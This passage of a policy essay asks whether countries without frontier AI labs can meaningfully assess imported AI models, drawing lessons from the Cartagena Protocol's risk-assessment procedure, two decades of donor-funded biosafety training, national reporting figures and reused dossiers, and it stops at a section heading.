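# Can countries without frontier labs meaningfully assess imported AI models? Lessons from the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety

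## What does it mean to assess an imported crop or an imported AI model?

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty on the movement of genetically modified organisms between countries. Governments adopted it in Montreal in January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global agreement on conserving species and ecosystems, and it took effect in 2003. Tsioumani (2021), in *Biosafety*, put the number of Parties (the states bound by it) at more than 170. An importing Party may refuse a modified organism or attach conditions to it, but it must base that decision on a risk assessment.

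Most governments are in a similar position with artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in two countries train nearly all of the most capable models, and other countries import them, usually without any procedure like the Protocol's.

### Living modified organisms and the case for a treaty

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) defines a living modified organism (LMO) as a living organism with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. Modern biotechnology means laboratory work on nucleic acids such as DNA, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families, where the technique overcomes natural barriers to reproduction. It does not include ordinary plant breeding. A modified maize seed is an LMO, but the cooking oil pressed from it is not, because the oil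 is not alive. Two early LMOs were Bt cotton, which produces its own insecticide, and Roundup-ready soybeans, which survive the weedkiller glyphosate.

Importing countries had several reasons to want a treaty. Modified genes might spread to a crop's wild relatives, an insecticidal plant might kill useful insects, and nobody could be sure of recalling an organism once it was in the fields. They also worried that a few companies would come to control the seed supply. Tsioumani notes that developers had aimed their crops at the farms and markets of rich countries. An importer with a different climate therefore could not assume that anyone had studied the crop in that climate. Canada and the United States already had national rules on biotechnology when talks on the parent convention began in 1987. Many developing countries were far behind, and the negotiators acknowledged in the Protocol's preamble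 that such countries had limited capabilities to cope with the risks.

Most developing countries and the European Union wanted the treaty to cover all modified products. The exporters that resisted were known as the "Miami Group", which *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues, 2003) lists as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. These countries wanted free trade in modified commodities and feared that governments would pass off protectionism as precaution. Talks broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, and a compromise took eleven more months.

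A food crisis in southern Africa in 2002, just before the treaty took effect, illustrates what an import decision can depend on. Three quarters of the maize donated by the United States might have been genetically modified, and the US government refused to mill it before export, so farmers could have planted it. Lesotho and Swaziland accepted the grain unmilled. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe said they would take it if it was milled, since flour cannot be planted. Zambia's government investigated and then refused it, partly to protect the country's farm exports to Europe. These governments were all considering the same maize but differed over planting, hunger and trade, and information from the exporter could not have settled those questions for them.

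### The Protocol's procedure

The main procedure, advance informed agreement, applies before the first shipment of an LMO intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. It does not cover LMOs in transit or those bound for a contained facility.

It begins with a written notification. The exporting Party sends this to the importer's national authority, or makes the exporter send it. Annex I of the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* lists the minimum contents, which include:

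- the identity of the organism and its parents
- the modification and the technique behind it
- the intended use and the quantity
- an existing risk assessment report
- the organism's legal status in the exporting country, with the reasons for any ban there
- a declaration that the information is correct

Regulators call a developer's package of data and analysis a dossier. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the exporting country must legally require the dossier to be accurate, and the importing country has 90 days to acknowledge receipt.

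Next comes the risk assessment. Annex III breaks it into six steps:

1. Identify any new characteristics of the LMO that could harm biological diversity in the environment likely to receive it, taking human health into account.
2. Evaluate how likely the harm is, given how much and in what way that environment will be exposed to the organism.
3. Evaluate the consequences if the harm does occur.
4. Estimate the overall risk from the likelihood and the consequences.
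5. Recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable and, where necessary, how to manage it.
6. Where the level of risk remains uncertain, ask for more information, manage the risk, or monitor the organism after release.

Under the annex, assessors should go case by case and compare the LMO with its unmodified parent. The annex also says that a lack of scientific knowledge does not necessarily indicate a particular level of risk, an absence of risk or an acceptable risk. Its repeated references to the receiving environment are probably its most important feature for an importer. The same modified maize raises different questions depending on whether maize has wild relatives in the importing country, and that country is usually better placed than the seed company to know whether it does.

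Article 15 is much less strict about who does this work. The importing Party must ensure that a risk assessment is carried out, but it may require the exporter to do it and the notifier to pay for it. The assessment must draw at least on the notification and other available scientific evidence. This is a sensible way for a poor country to save money, but it also means that a government can meet its obligation without growing any plants or checking any measurements, while the company that hopes to sell the seed writes the analysis.

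Under Article 10, the importer has 270 days from receipt of the notification to announce a decision. It can approve the import with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information (which pauses the deadline), or extend the deadline by a defined period. It must give reasons unless it consents unconditionally. The importer's silence does not count as consent. The procedure also takes a precautionary approach by letting a Party act to avoid possible harm without scientific certainty about that harm. Article 12 lets the importer reopen its decision at any time in light of new scientific information.

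Finally, the importer sends its decision to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's public database, where Parties also post summaries of their risk assessments. A notifier may ask to keep some of its information confidential, but not the general description of the organism or the summary of the risk assessment. A regulator in a third country can therefore read the conclusions but may never see the data behind them.

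Commodities for food, feed or processing follow a simpler procedure under Article 11, which doesn't require anyone to notify each importing country. A Party that approves such an LMO for domestic use must report the decision to the Clearing-House within 15 days, along with a risk assessment report. Other countries can look it up there and may then decide under their own laws. A developing country without such a law may declare that it will decide within 270 days, based on an Annex III assessment. A country's failure to decide implies neither consent nor refusal. Importing countries are therefore responsible for noticing new products and acting on them.

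### How an AI model enters a country

A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind today's chatbots, is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets these by training the model on text, images and code, and anyone who has them can run the model. An imported model reaches its users in one of three ways.

An imported AI model most often arrives as an online service. When a user in Nairobi types a question, the text travels to a data centre that may be on another continent, and the model's answer is sent back. Software can also use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay with the developer, who can alter the model or cut off access. An evaluator in the importing country normally has only black-box access, meaning they can see the inputs and outputs but not the model's internals,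 which limits what testing can reveal.

Some developers publish their model's weights for anyone to download. A ministry or university can run such an open-weight model on its own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and can examine the model's internal workings (white-box access). The developer cannot take the model back. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, warns in its *Preliminary Report* that other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and that the developer cannot see or stop the misuse.

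Third, a model can arrive inside another product, such as a hospital records system or a bank's customer service line. The buyer deals with the vendor of that product and may not know which model it contains or when the vendor switches models. None of the three routes involves a shipment that a customs officer could hold, which is one of several differences between models and crops.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and red-team tests

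An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a model can do, how reliably it does it and what harm it might cause. One common form is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of PhD-level science questions. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best models answered 36% of them correctly in 2023 and answer around 95% correctly now. When scores are that high, people can no longer use the benchmark to tell a very capable model from a better one.

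In a red-team test, testers work without a fixed list of questions. They play a fraudster, a hacker or a careless user and try to make the model do something it should refuse to do. Local knowledge helps a good deal. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, to which safeguards designed elsewhere may be poorly suited.

Benchmarks and red-team tests usually examine a model by itself. The panel argues that evaluations should cover the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, surroundings and users. A model that translates well in a laboratory can still be dangerous in a clinic if the nurse has no way to notice an error.

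Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The system card serves roughly the same purpose as the dossier for a modified crop, but no equivalent of Annex I specifies what it must contain.

### Countries with and without frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of these models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites figures showing that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Other countries also build models, with Mistral in France and Falcon in the United Arab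 Emirates among the better known, and there are projects in India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. A country without a frontier lab may therefore have many AI engineers or hardly any, and the two cases call for different advice.

The panel found that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or to take a meaningful part in governing them. Most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. The UN News (2026) summary attributes that dependence to developing countries, which makes the problem look narrower than the panel found.

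The finding is the broad consensus of a large and varied group of specialists, and nothing in the distribution of models and computing power contradicts it. But the panel did not count the countries that can and cannot assess a frontier model, or define what a country must be able to do to qualify. It calls national capacity "undermeasured" and notes that the usual frameworks count inputs such as investments, training programmes and institutions. The finding also concerns the most capable models considered as a whole, so it does not settle whether a country could answer a narrower question about one of them.

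The panel's later work suggests that some could. Its November 2026 brief on capacity, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises, describes test sets that countries develop with native speakers to see how a system performs in their languages. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief also presents adapting open-weight models and building task-specific systems as alternatives to frontier development. A country that chose either would still have to find out whether the result worked.

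### What makes an assessment meaningful

From here on, an assessment is "meaningful" if it meets three conditions: the assessor uses its own means to establish a fact relevant to a decision, the finding can contradict the developer's claims, and the finding can change the decision.

The panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Suppose a health ministry is thinking of buying a translation tool for its clinics, and asks nurses who speak Tigrinya to run two hundred real instructions through it and count the dangerous errors. This test meets all three conditions because the ministry produces the count itself, the count could contradict the vendor's claim that the tool supports the language, and the ministry has not yet signed the contract.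 The test requires neither a supercomputer nor access to the model's weights. If the ministry had already signed a five-year contract with no way out, the same test would fail the third condition, however well the nurses did it.

The standard requires only one relevant fact, not a full account of the model. A count of translation errors, for example, does not show whether the same model would help someone plan a cyberattack. But the assessor must establish that fact, so a careful summary of the developer's dossier does not pass. Reanalysing the developer's raw data and finding a mistake would pass, so "own means" need not include a laboratory. A country may also have good reason to rely on another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for its own decision, but reliance is a different activity from assessment.

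By this measure, the Protocol gives importers the legal power to disagree with an exporter and refuse the product. Article 15 does not require them to establish anything for themselves. To do so, they would need trained people and money, which two decades of donor-funded training were supposed to help supply.

The facts that matter depend on the decision, and a government may face at least three decisions about AI. The first is whether to admit a model to the country at all. This is the closest counterpart to Article 10 and by far the hardest, because the model may serve millions of people for unlisted purposes and the gravest risks may come from rare misuse. Refusal is also difficult to enforce once the weights are free to download.

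Assessing a model to buy for a public service is narrower in scope. The buyer knows the task, the users and the languages, and can try competing products on the same cases. It can reject a model by not buying it, and the contract can give it the right to test the model.

The third decision, whether to keep the model, restrict it or switch it off, recurs for as long as the model is in use. Developers update models and people find new uses for them, so test results from the time of purchase go out of date. Later evidence comes from incident reports, complaints and repeated tests. For an online service, the developer holds much of the usage data, and the panel found no common standard for analysing such data while protecting privacy. With downloaded weights, the developer may have no usage data, and any records will be those kept by the hospital or ministry running the model.

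## What did two decades of donor-funded biosafety training achieve?

The Cartagena Protocol let importing countries refuse a modified crop based on a risk assessment. When they joined, many had no biosafety law, no office to receive applications and few people who could judge them. In 1997, donors began paying to fill these gaps. Most Parties now have an office and some staff. Far fewer have had a real application for a modified seed to practise on, and most governments in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean still report that they lack the money to do the job properly.

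### The first programme, 1997 to 2005

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), the international fund that serves as the Protocol's financial mechanism, supported most of the effort. In 2000, three years before the treaty took effect, the GEF's council approved a strategy to prepare countries for it, and spending on biosafety then rose considerably. The GEF Evaluation Office (2006) lists the projects funded under the strategy. One, run by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), helped 100 countries draw up a national biosafety framework, meaning the laws, institutions and procedures for deciding on LMOs, and an add-on included 20 more. Twelve countries had projects to put a framework into practice, and 50 received help with the Biosafety Clearing-House.

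For every country that was implementing a biosafety framework, ten were drafting one. Drafting is mostly desk work. Officials review existing laws, write a new one, choose an authority to make decisions and set out how it will handle applications. A government needs all of this before it can lawfully refuse a shipment, but it can finish the work without assessing any organisms.

In November 2004 the GEF council asked the Evaluation Office, which reports to it directly, to find out what the GEF's biosafety funding had achieved. The evaluators reviewed projects from 1997 to 2005, visited 11 countries, interviewed and surveyed the people involved, and used an outside review of the toolkit that UNEP gave to participating countries. The 11 countries are a small sample of the 142 that the office counted as having received support, and the office is part of the fund, so it was not fully independent.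 But it criticised the GEF's central biosafety project quite sharply, which makes its findings easier to trust.

GEF support mainly helped countries ratify the Protocol sooner and start carrying it out. The evaluators judged the support neutral in the dispute over genetically modified crops, which mattered because both sides suspected donors of pushing a view. Every country they evaluated gained some scientific and administrative capacity, although the amount varied.

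Risk assessment was the weak part. The evaluators described the training as general and introductory, and said that few countries had linked biosafety to their existing systems for managing other risks. The framework project's designers had underestimated the time and money the work would take, and had provided too little technical support. The project worked well in countries that already had some experience of biosafety and some competent people, but less well in the countries that had neither and needed it most.

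A short course can teach an official the six steps of Annex III, the Protocol's method for assessing risk. To apply them, the official must also judge, for example, whether a field trial had enough plots to detect harm to a useful insect. That takes statistics, ecology and some practice with earlier applications. An official who already had these could use a short course to learn the treaty's requirements, but a beginner would learn little more than the vocabulary. The experienced countries might also have made much of their progress without the project. The evaluation could not rule this out because it had no comparison group of similar countries that received no support.

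The evaluators recommended longer training for specialists, fitted to each country's conditions. They also expected demand for funding to grow as countries moved from writing frameworks to running them, because they would need to equip laboratories. Neighbouring countries might have shared some of that cost. By 2006 they were exchanging information, but only the countries then joining the European Union had harmonised their scientific and legal rules.

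### The United Nations University's estimate and the question of bans

A 2008 United Nations University study was more pessimistic. It estimated spending on biotechnology and biosafety training at $135 million over 15 years, and concluded that more than 100 countries were still unable to manage the technology. Some countries had resorted to bans.

The sum comes to $9 million a year, or an average of $90,000 for each of 100 countries. Donors spread the money unevenly, so some countries received much more and others almost nothing. The average would pay for workshops and perhaps a few salaries, but not for building and running a laboratory.

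A ban can be a considered choice, for instance where a country depends on exports to buyers who reject modified crops. A government can also impose one because it has no means of telling one product from another. Zambia's refusal of modified food aid in 2002 only partly fits this second case, though it is often used as the example, because laboratory work could not have removed the government's worry about exports to Europe. The refusal also wasn't a failure of the training, since it came before the Protocol took effect and before most of the GEF projects were far along, but it does show that a food crisis is a bad time to start working out whom to consult.

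### What Parties reported in 2020

Every five years or so, the Parties must review how well the Protocol is working. For the fourth review, CBD's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) drew mainly on national reports, in which each government answers standard questions about itself. (CBD here means the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which also serves the Protocol.)

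The percentages cover only some of the Protocol's Parties. Of the 171 Parties at the time, 99 had filed a complete report by the cut-off in January 2020. To measure change, the secretariat counted only those that had also answered a similar question about a decade earlier, which left at most 94 Parties for some questions and 71 for others. The table shows the number of Parties behind each percentage, and the last column is calculated from those numbers.

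| What Parties reported | Number of Parties | Share of Parties counted | Share of all 171 Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and administrative measures fully in place | 51 | 55% | 30% |
| Capacity to assess LMOs that may cause harm | 54 | 77% | 32% |
| Risk assessments carried out in the reporting period | 43 | 61% | 25% |
| Notification received of an LMO for release into the environment | 19 | 21% | 11% |
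| Import decision taken on such an LMO | 15 | 19% | 9% |
| Predictable and reliable funding | 25 | 35% | 15% |

The figures in the last column are minimums, because some of the Parties left out of the count must also have assessed organisms or had steady funding. Those in the column before it are probably too high for the whole membership, since governments that file their reports on time are likely to be better organised than those that do not. The true figures lie between the two, and the gap is wide in most rows.

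Nobody checked the answers either. Although 77% claimed the capacity to assess LMOs, 65% (64 Parties, on a wider count) said they needed further guidance on specific topics in risk assessment. In Africa, 97% said so. An official who had taken a course and knew its limits could give both answers in good faith. But then "capacity to assess" means something closer to "we have people who know how an assessment is done" than to the meaningful assessment described in the previous section, in which the assessor establishes a fact by its own means.

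Training figures have the same limitation. Among the Parties counted, 93% reported that somebody in the country had been trained in risk assessment. Twenty-two reported fewer than ten trained people, 25 reported 10 to 49, and nine reported 100 or more. The figures do not show how many of these people stayed in the job, and a small ministry that loses two of its three specialists loses most of the expertise the donor paid for.

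The volume of work varied widely between Parties. Of those that had carried out risk assessments, a quarter had done 100 or more in the reporting period, while 29% had done fewer than ten. Only 19 Parties had received an application to release a modified organism into the environment, the kind of application the Protocol's main procedure exists to handle. Of the 15 that had taken a decision, seven reported an approval with conditions, two an approval without conditions and two a prohibition. The share of Parties that had received an application and the share that had taken a decision had both fallen by about 13 or 14 percentage points since the earlier reports. Some of the fall is an artefact, because the secretariat had previously asked whether a Party had ever received an application and this time asked only about the current period.

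Countries' reports on whether training had met their needs differed sharply by region. In the group that covers Western Europe and several other rich countries, 83% of Parties reported no remaining needs. The figure was 13% in Asia and the Pacific and 13% in Central and Eastern Europe. It was zero in Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean, as it had been at the start of the decade.

The figure of zero is limited evidence because a Party counted as satisfied only if it reported no capacity-building needs at all, which few regulators anywhere would do. Governments also know that donors read these reports, and a country that declares its needs met loses an argument for its next grant. The answers about notifications and decisions are more useful here because they concern events, and governments have less reason to slant them.

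### The fifth round of reports

Parties filed their next set of reports in 2026. According to CBD's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026), 119 Parties (69%) met the February deadline, and 135 had filed by June. By late November, the secretariat's online tally, CBD's *CPB - Fifth National Report*, covered 149. The tally and the official fifth assessment cover different sets of countries because CBD (2026) had warned Parties that it would leave late reports out of the assessment.

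In the tally, 64 Parties (43%) have their national measures fully in place, another 69 have them partially in place, and only one has taken none. In 2020, 51 Parties (55%) had them fully in place. The percentage most likely fell because the newer count includes many countries that the older one left out, and these are further behind. If the wider count is the better guide, the 2020 percentages overstated the progress of the Parties as a whole.

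Staffing looks much as it did in 2020, when 94% of Parties had permanent biosafety staff, according to the CBD decision that closed the fourth assessment. In the 2026 tally, 91% have qualified staff. The share of Parties that think they have enough staff fell from 47% to 38%, though the same caution about who is counted applies.

The number of qualified staff a country needs evidently depends on how much they must do alone. About half of the African Parties with qualified staff have ten people or more, yet only about one in ten of these Parties considers its number adequate. In Central and Eastern Europe, about half have between one and four people, and roughly seven in ten consider that adequate. Many of these European countries belong to the European Union, where a common agency assesses applications for the whole bloc, so a few national officials can be enough.

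Funding is the bleakest part of the new reports. Seventy per cent of Parties have biosafety funding in their national budgets. Of the 101 that reported whether it was adequate, 38 said it was. None of the 27 African Parties that answered said so, and only one of the 13 from Latin America and the Caribbean did. Including the countries with no national funding, about a quarter of the 149 Parties report adequate funding from their own budgets.

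Government delegates met in Nairobi in August 2026 to prepare recommendations on the Protocol's fifth assessment. Vanuatu, speaking for Pacific island states, said that almost three-quarters of Parties had insufficient national resources or none, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the talks, *28th Meeting of the CBD Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical, and Technological Advice* (2026). Peru said that 80% of Parties still lacked capacity in identification. In 2020, however, 77% had reported that they could identify living modified organisms (LMOs).

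Both figures could reflect honest reporting. The 2020 figure came from a general question about capacity. In the new reporting format, which CBD's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lays out indicator by indicator, countries are also asked whether they have access to the necessary technical infrastructure and to certified reference materials (samples of known composition, against which a laboratory checks its tests). A ministry that says it can identify modified maize may have to report that it has no reference sample to compare it with. Anyone designing a survey of national capacity to evaluate AI should expect much less favourable answers to questions about equipment and completed tests than to questions about capability.

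The delegates in Nairobi agreed to recommend that the Parties note "with concern" the persistent gaps, especially in risk assessment but also in detecting and identifying LMOs. They recognised that new modification techniques were making this work harder. They also asked for ways to collect qualitative information, after the European Union pointed out that the assessment had ignored the free-text parts of the national reports, where governments can explain their yes-or-no answers.

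Their recommendations went to the Parties' meeting in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The meeting was part of a larger biodiversity conference that adopted nearly 50 decisions, including one on the risk assessment of LMOs, according to CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The secretariat had also invited nominations for a training workshop in Yerevan on risk assessment and the Clearing-House. CBD's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* gives the workshop's length as two days. One workshop is not a whole training programme, but this one is still short, twenty years after the GEF's evaluators asked for longer training.

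### What lasted after the grants

What a country still does five or ten years after a donor's project ends matters more than the project's final report. National biosafety frameworks offer a rough test of what lasted, because the GEF paid for most of them between 2001 and 2006 on the understanding that countries would turn them into law and use them.

In the 2020 analysis, 80 Parties had at least one law, regulation or guideline specifically on biosafety. Since the start of the decade, the number with a biosafety law had risen by ten and the number with regulations by 12. In June 2026, the Compliance Committee, which follows up on Parties' obligations, welcomed Mauritania's publication of its biosafety law.

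Other countries never got past the draft. The CBD committee named seven Parties that had reported partial measures but had published either nothing in the Clearing-House or only the framework from the UNEP project: Bahrain, the Central African Republic, Chad, Gabon, Paraguay, Solomon Islands and Turkmenistan. Seven is a small share of some 170 Parties, and some of the seven may have rules they never uploaded. But the committee concluded that its efforts on biosafety legislation, which had limited funding, had produced only limited progress, and that political will was lacking as well as support.

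Thirteen Parties had not given the Clearing-House the details of a competent national authority, the office that receives applications and decides on them. Exporters therefore had no listed office to notify of a shipment to those countries. A trained assessor in a university or another ministry would not help much if the notification never arrived.

Even the reporting depends on donors. The GEF paid for a project, including regional workshops, to help eligible countries prepare their fifth national reports, and UNEP later gave individual help to some that had missed the deadline. Belize and Libya, which the Parties had cautioned for failing to report, caught up after receiving GEF funding. The help worked, but it also means that part of the evidence on whether countries can run their own biosafety systems comes from reports that some of them could not produce unaided.

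### Who pays now

Each eligible country receives a national allocation from the GEF and decides which of its environmental projects to spend it on. Biosafety has no large fund of its own, so a biosafety laboratory has to compete for money with forests and national parks, and usually with more powerful ministries. The GEF also keeps a small reserve for regional and global projects under the Cartagena Protocol and a related agreement on genetic resources. Its representatives told the Nairobi meeting that this reserve leaves less money for other biodiversity work.

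Importing countries have tried to change the arrangement. In an earlier CBD decision, the Parties recommended asking the GEF to strengthen its dedicated funding for the Protocol. In Nairobi, they discussed whether to call for "direct, adequate, predictable, and dedicated" funding channels. Malawi called the provision critical, Norway and the European Union wanted more discussion, and Japan objected to the word "direct". The whole paragraph went forward to Yerevan in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on.

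The wider fund is also shrinking. An Indigenous peoples' forum told the Nairobi meeting that pledges for the GEF's ninth four-year funding round stood at $3.9 billion, down from $5.2 billion for the eighth, and the African Group put the cut at close to 27%. Announcements at Yerevan included $560 million under the ninth round and a related biodiversity fund. These sums are for biodiversity or the environment in general, and how much reaches biosafety offices depends on choices each country has yet to make.

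Funding from other sources had already declined. In 2020, 31 Parties had raised money beyond their regular national budgets, 13 fewer than at the start of the decade. About half of those 31 had received less than $100,000. Several governments complained that GEF money was hard to get and that projects took a long time to prepare, and some had failed to get any for biosafety.

The United States never joined the Protocol, but its aid agency, USAID, also supported biosafety work in Africa until the US government closed the agency in 2025. African complaints about money in the fifth reports concern national budgets, so they do not measure that loss and would probably have been much the same without it. But the closure shows that a change of government in a donor country can end a training programme abroad, and the regulators who depend on it have no say. The arrangement was also awkward from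 the beginning, because a leading exporter of modified crops was helping to train officials who might have to judge them.

### Too little money or too few applications?

Donors can reasonably argue that their training strengthened biosafety regulation in importing countries, on a budget that was modest by a seed company's standards. Before the Protocol, many of these countries had no legal means of asking a seed company for a risk assessment, and now most of them do. In the 2020 analysis, 65% of Parties considered their institutions adequate for the Protocol's administrative work, up 20 percentage points over the decade. The share of African Parties with permanent biosafety staff rose by 17 points. The number of decisions on LMOs in the Clearing-House grew from 650 in January 2012 to 2,134 in January 2020, and the proportion with a risk assessment attached rose from 79% to 96%. The next section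 examines how good those assessments were and how many were shaped by a common template.

The defence is convincing on administration but weaker on assessment. Judging by the African figures, the reason may be that regulators received more guidance but no more applications to use it on. Between the start of the decade and 2020, the share of African Parties that used guidance documents for risk assessment rose by 11 points, to 58%. The share that carried out risk assessments did not change, nor did the share that received notifications of LMOs for release.

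That points to a shortage of practice. A regulator who sees one application in five years cannot get good at judging them, however well the course was taught, and will have forgotten much of the training by the time the second one arrives. The GEF's evaluators similarly found in 2006 that the same kind of project achieved more in countries that already had experience. If money had been the only constraint, the least experienced countries should have gained the most, because they started with so little.

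A shortage of applications cannot be the whole explanation, though. In 2020, 43 Parties had carried out risk assessments, but only 15 had decided on an import for release into the environment. Many of the others were presumably assessing commodities for food and feed, or organisms developed at home. The simpler procedure for commodities does not depend on an application, so regulators could look for commodities to assess without waiting for one. But poorly funded offices lack the staff time to do this, and the laboratories and reference samples they would need for any testing.

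Each shortage also makes the other worse. A finance ministry has little reason to pay for specialists who received no applications last year. When an application does come in, the specialists have left, and the government either relies on the company's own analysis or refuses the product to be safe. To outsiders, this looks like a failure of training, so another workshop seems the obvious remedy.

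A lack of applications seems to explain weak skill in assessing modified seed better than a lack of money does, but money seems the better explanation for missing laboratories and for staff who leave. These conclusions are tentative because the published figures are regional totals. Rich regions have more money, experience and scientists, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. Comparing individual countries with similar budgets but different numbers of applications would be a better test.

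Practice should be easier to get with AI than it was in biosafety. A health ministry can practise on a chatbot without waiting for a foreign company to apply, since its staff are probably using one already, and it can run the same test on several models in a week. Lack of practice would then be no excuse, and lack of people and money would matter more.

Pooling the work is the most promising answer to both shortages in biosafety. Ten countries that each receive an application every few years would together give a shared panel several a year, enough to keep specialists busy and justify a laboratory. The European Union's newer members learned this when they joined. For other countries, the delegates in Nairobi recommended the more modest step of forming regional networks of experts to review one another's risk assessments. The GEF's original projects had also promised regional cooperation,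 but the evaluators found in 2006 that it had fallen short of what was planned.

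## What did standard templates do to biosafety risk assessment?

Importing countries used standard documents for much of their work under the Cartagena Protocol. Their officials drafted national laws from a toolkit and assessed risks using published guidance and forms. A seed company could also use the dossier for its first importing country as a template and submit much the same file to the next. These documents made risk assessments easier to produce, and the number in the Biosafety Clearing-House quadrupled between 2012 and 2020. But the Protocol's secretariat had no data on how many were scientifically sound.

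### A toolkit for writing laws

UNEP used GEF money to help some 120 countries draft national biosafety frameworks, and it gave them a common toolkit. This step-by-step guide covered the law, the institutions that would apply it and the training of their staff.

For an outside review of the toolkit, the Athena Institute emailed questionnaires, and biosafety specialists visited countries to conduct long interviews. According to the GEF's Independent Evaluation Office, the reviewers found the toolkit broadly consistent with the Protocol and useful for starting work on a law. They also wanted clearer technical guidance, more adaptation to each country's conditions and a closer match between the regulations and their implementation.

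Many of the respondents' complaints were about shortages of money and staff, poor coordination between ministries and low public participation, which rewriting the toolkit would not have fixed. But a template can cause a mismatch between regulations and their implementation. For example, a model law might call for a scientific committee with a specialist in every relevant field, which is reasonable in a country with several universities but unworkable in one with two geneticists.

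It is harder to establish how similar the resulting frameworks were. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office reviewed 38 completed frameworks, but its summary doesn't measure how much they had in common. The 2020 CBD analysis shows some convergence. By then, 83% of the Parties counted had rules for deciding on imports of modified commodities, up 13 percentage points since the start of the decade. 76% had a legal requirement, at least to some extent, for exporters to notify the importing country's authority before shipping an LMO for release, up 14 points. In Latin America and the Caribbean, both figures rose by 31 points.

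The treaty calls for those rules, though, so national laws would probably have grown more alike without any toolkit. Similarity is a problem only where countries differ in something that matters for risk. In 2020, 24 of the Parties with full or partial measures were in centres of origin, the regions where people first domesticated a crop and where its wild relatives often still grow. A biosafety law in such a country ought to cover those relatives. A researcher could check whether the draft frameworks in the Clearing-House reflect such differences by removing the passages that repeat the treaty and seeing whether the rest would fit any other country equally well.

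### Dossiers that travel

The Protocol encourages companies to reuse their dossiers, because every notification must include an existing risk assessment report. Much of this reuse is sensible. The DNA a company has inserted into a line of maize is the same in Kenya as in Brazil, so it would be wasteful for each government to sequence it again. But the plants' surroundings differ between countries, and the next section looks at whether the company's data still apply in the new surroundings.

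Reuse also affects how officials work. The company can arrange its file under the six steps of Annex III and supply a conclusion for each. The official then checks a finished assessment for errors. Omissions are harder to find than errors, because nothing in the file will prompt the official to think of, for example, a local species of bee that the company left out.

It is unclear how much the published assessments repeat one another. In 2020, 58% of Parties told the CBD that they had adopted common approaches to risk assessment with other countries, up 13 percentage points, but countries can share a method without sharing any text. A shared method also need not lead to more assessment. Latin America and the Caribbean had the largest rise in common approaches, at 23 points, while the share of its Parties that had carried out a risk assessment fell by 15 points. However, the count includes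 only about a dozen countries from that region, so each change reflects just two or three of them.

The secretariat's count of reports can't settle the matter, because the secretariat matched reports to decisions without comparing the reports with each other. If ten countries approve the same soybean based on the same dossier and each files a report, the count rises by ten.

### 2,055 reports of unknown quality

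In their strategic plan for 2011 to 2020, the Parties used the ratio of risk assessment reports to decisions as a sign of progress. To calculate it, the secretariat checked whether countries had filed a matching report for each decision in the Clearing-House on releasing LMOs into the environment or using them for food, feed or processing. The last column of the table shows the difference between the numbers of decisions and reports.

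| Date | Decisions on LMOs | Risk assessment reports | Ratio | Decisions without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 650 | 514 | 79% | 136 |
| January 2016 | 1,299 | 1,198 | 92% | 101 |
| January 2020 | 2,134 | 2,055 | 96% | 79 |

Countries became better at filing reports. Over the eight years, they added 1,484 decisions and 1,541 reports. If each decision has at most one report, at least 57 of the new reports were for decisions already in the database in 2012, so some of the improvement came from catching up on old paperwork. Better filing is useful because regulators elsewhere can at least read the conclusions, but it isn't evidence of better assessment. The Protocol also requires countries to submit a report with each decision on a commodity, which would raise the ratio of reports to decisions whatever the reports contained.

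The same plan had another indicator, the number of reports that comply with the Protocol. CBD interpreted these as summaries of assessments that were scientifically sound and transparent, dealt with each LMO case by case, and considered its intended use and likely receiving environment. The secretariat had no data for this indicator. A two-year study of local insects and a page copied from the applicant would each count as one report, so the 96% doesn't show how many assessments were careful.

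The denominator also omits decisions that countries never published, so those decisions cannot lower the ratio. At least ten Parties each reported carrying out 100 or more risk assessments in the latest reporting period, or at least 1,000 in total. Over roughly the same years, from January 2016 to January 2020, the Clearing-House gained 857 reports from all countries combined. Part of the difference may be assessments for laboratory work, which the ratio excludes, and part may be decisions that nobody uploaded.

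Measuring quality would not have been very hard. The secretariat could have picked 100 reports at random and asked two outside specialists to check whether each met the secretariat's own definition of compliance and whether it contained any evidence that had not come from the applicant. A sample of that size is accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough when the true figure could be almost anything. Governments might have objected to outsiders grading them, but the regional review networks that delegates proposed in Nairobi could produce similar information and cause less offence.

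### The dispute over guidance

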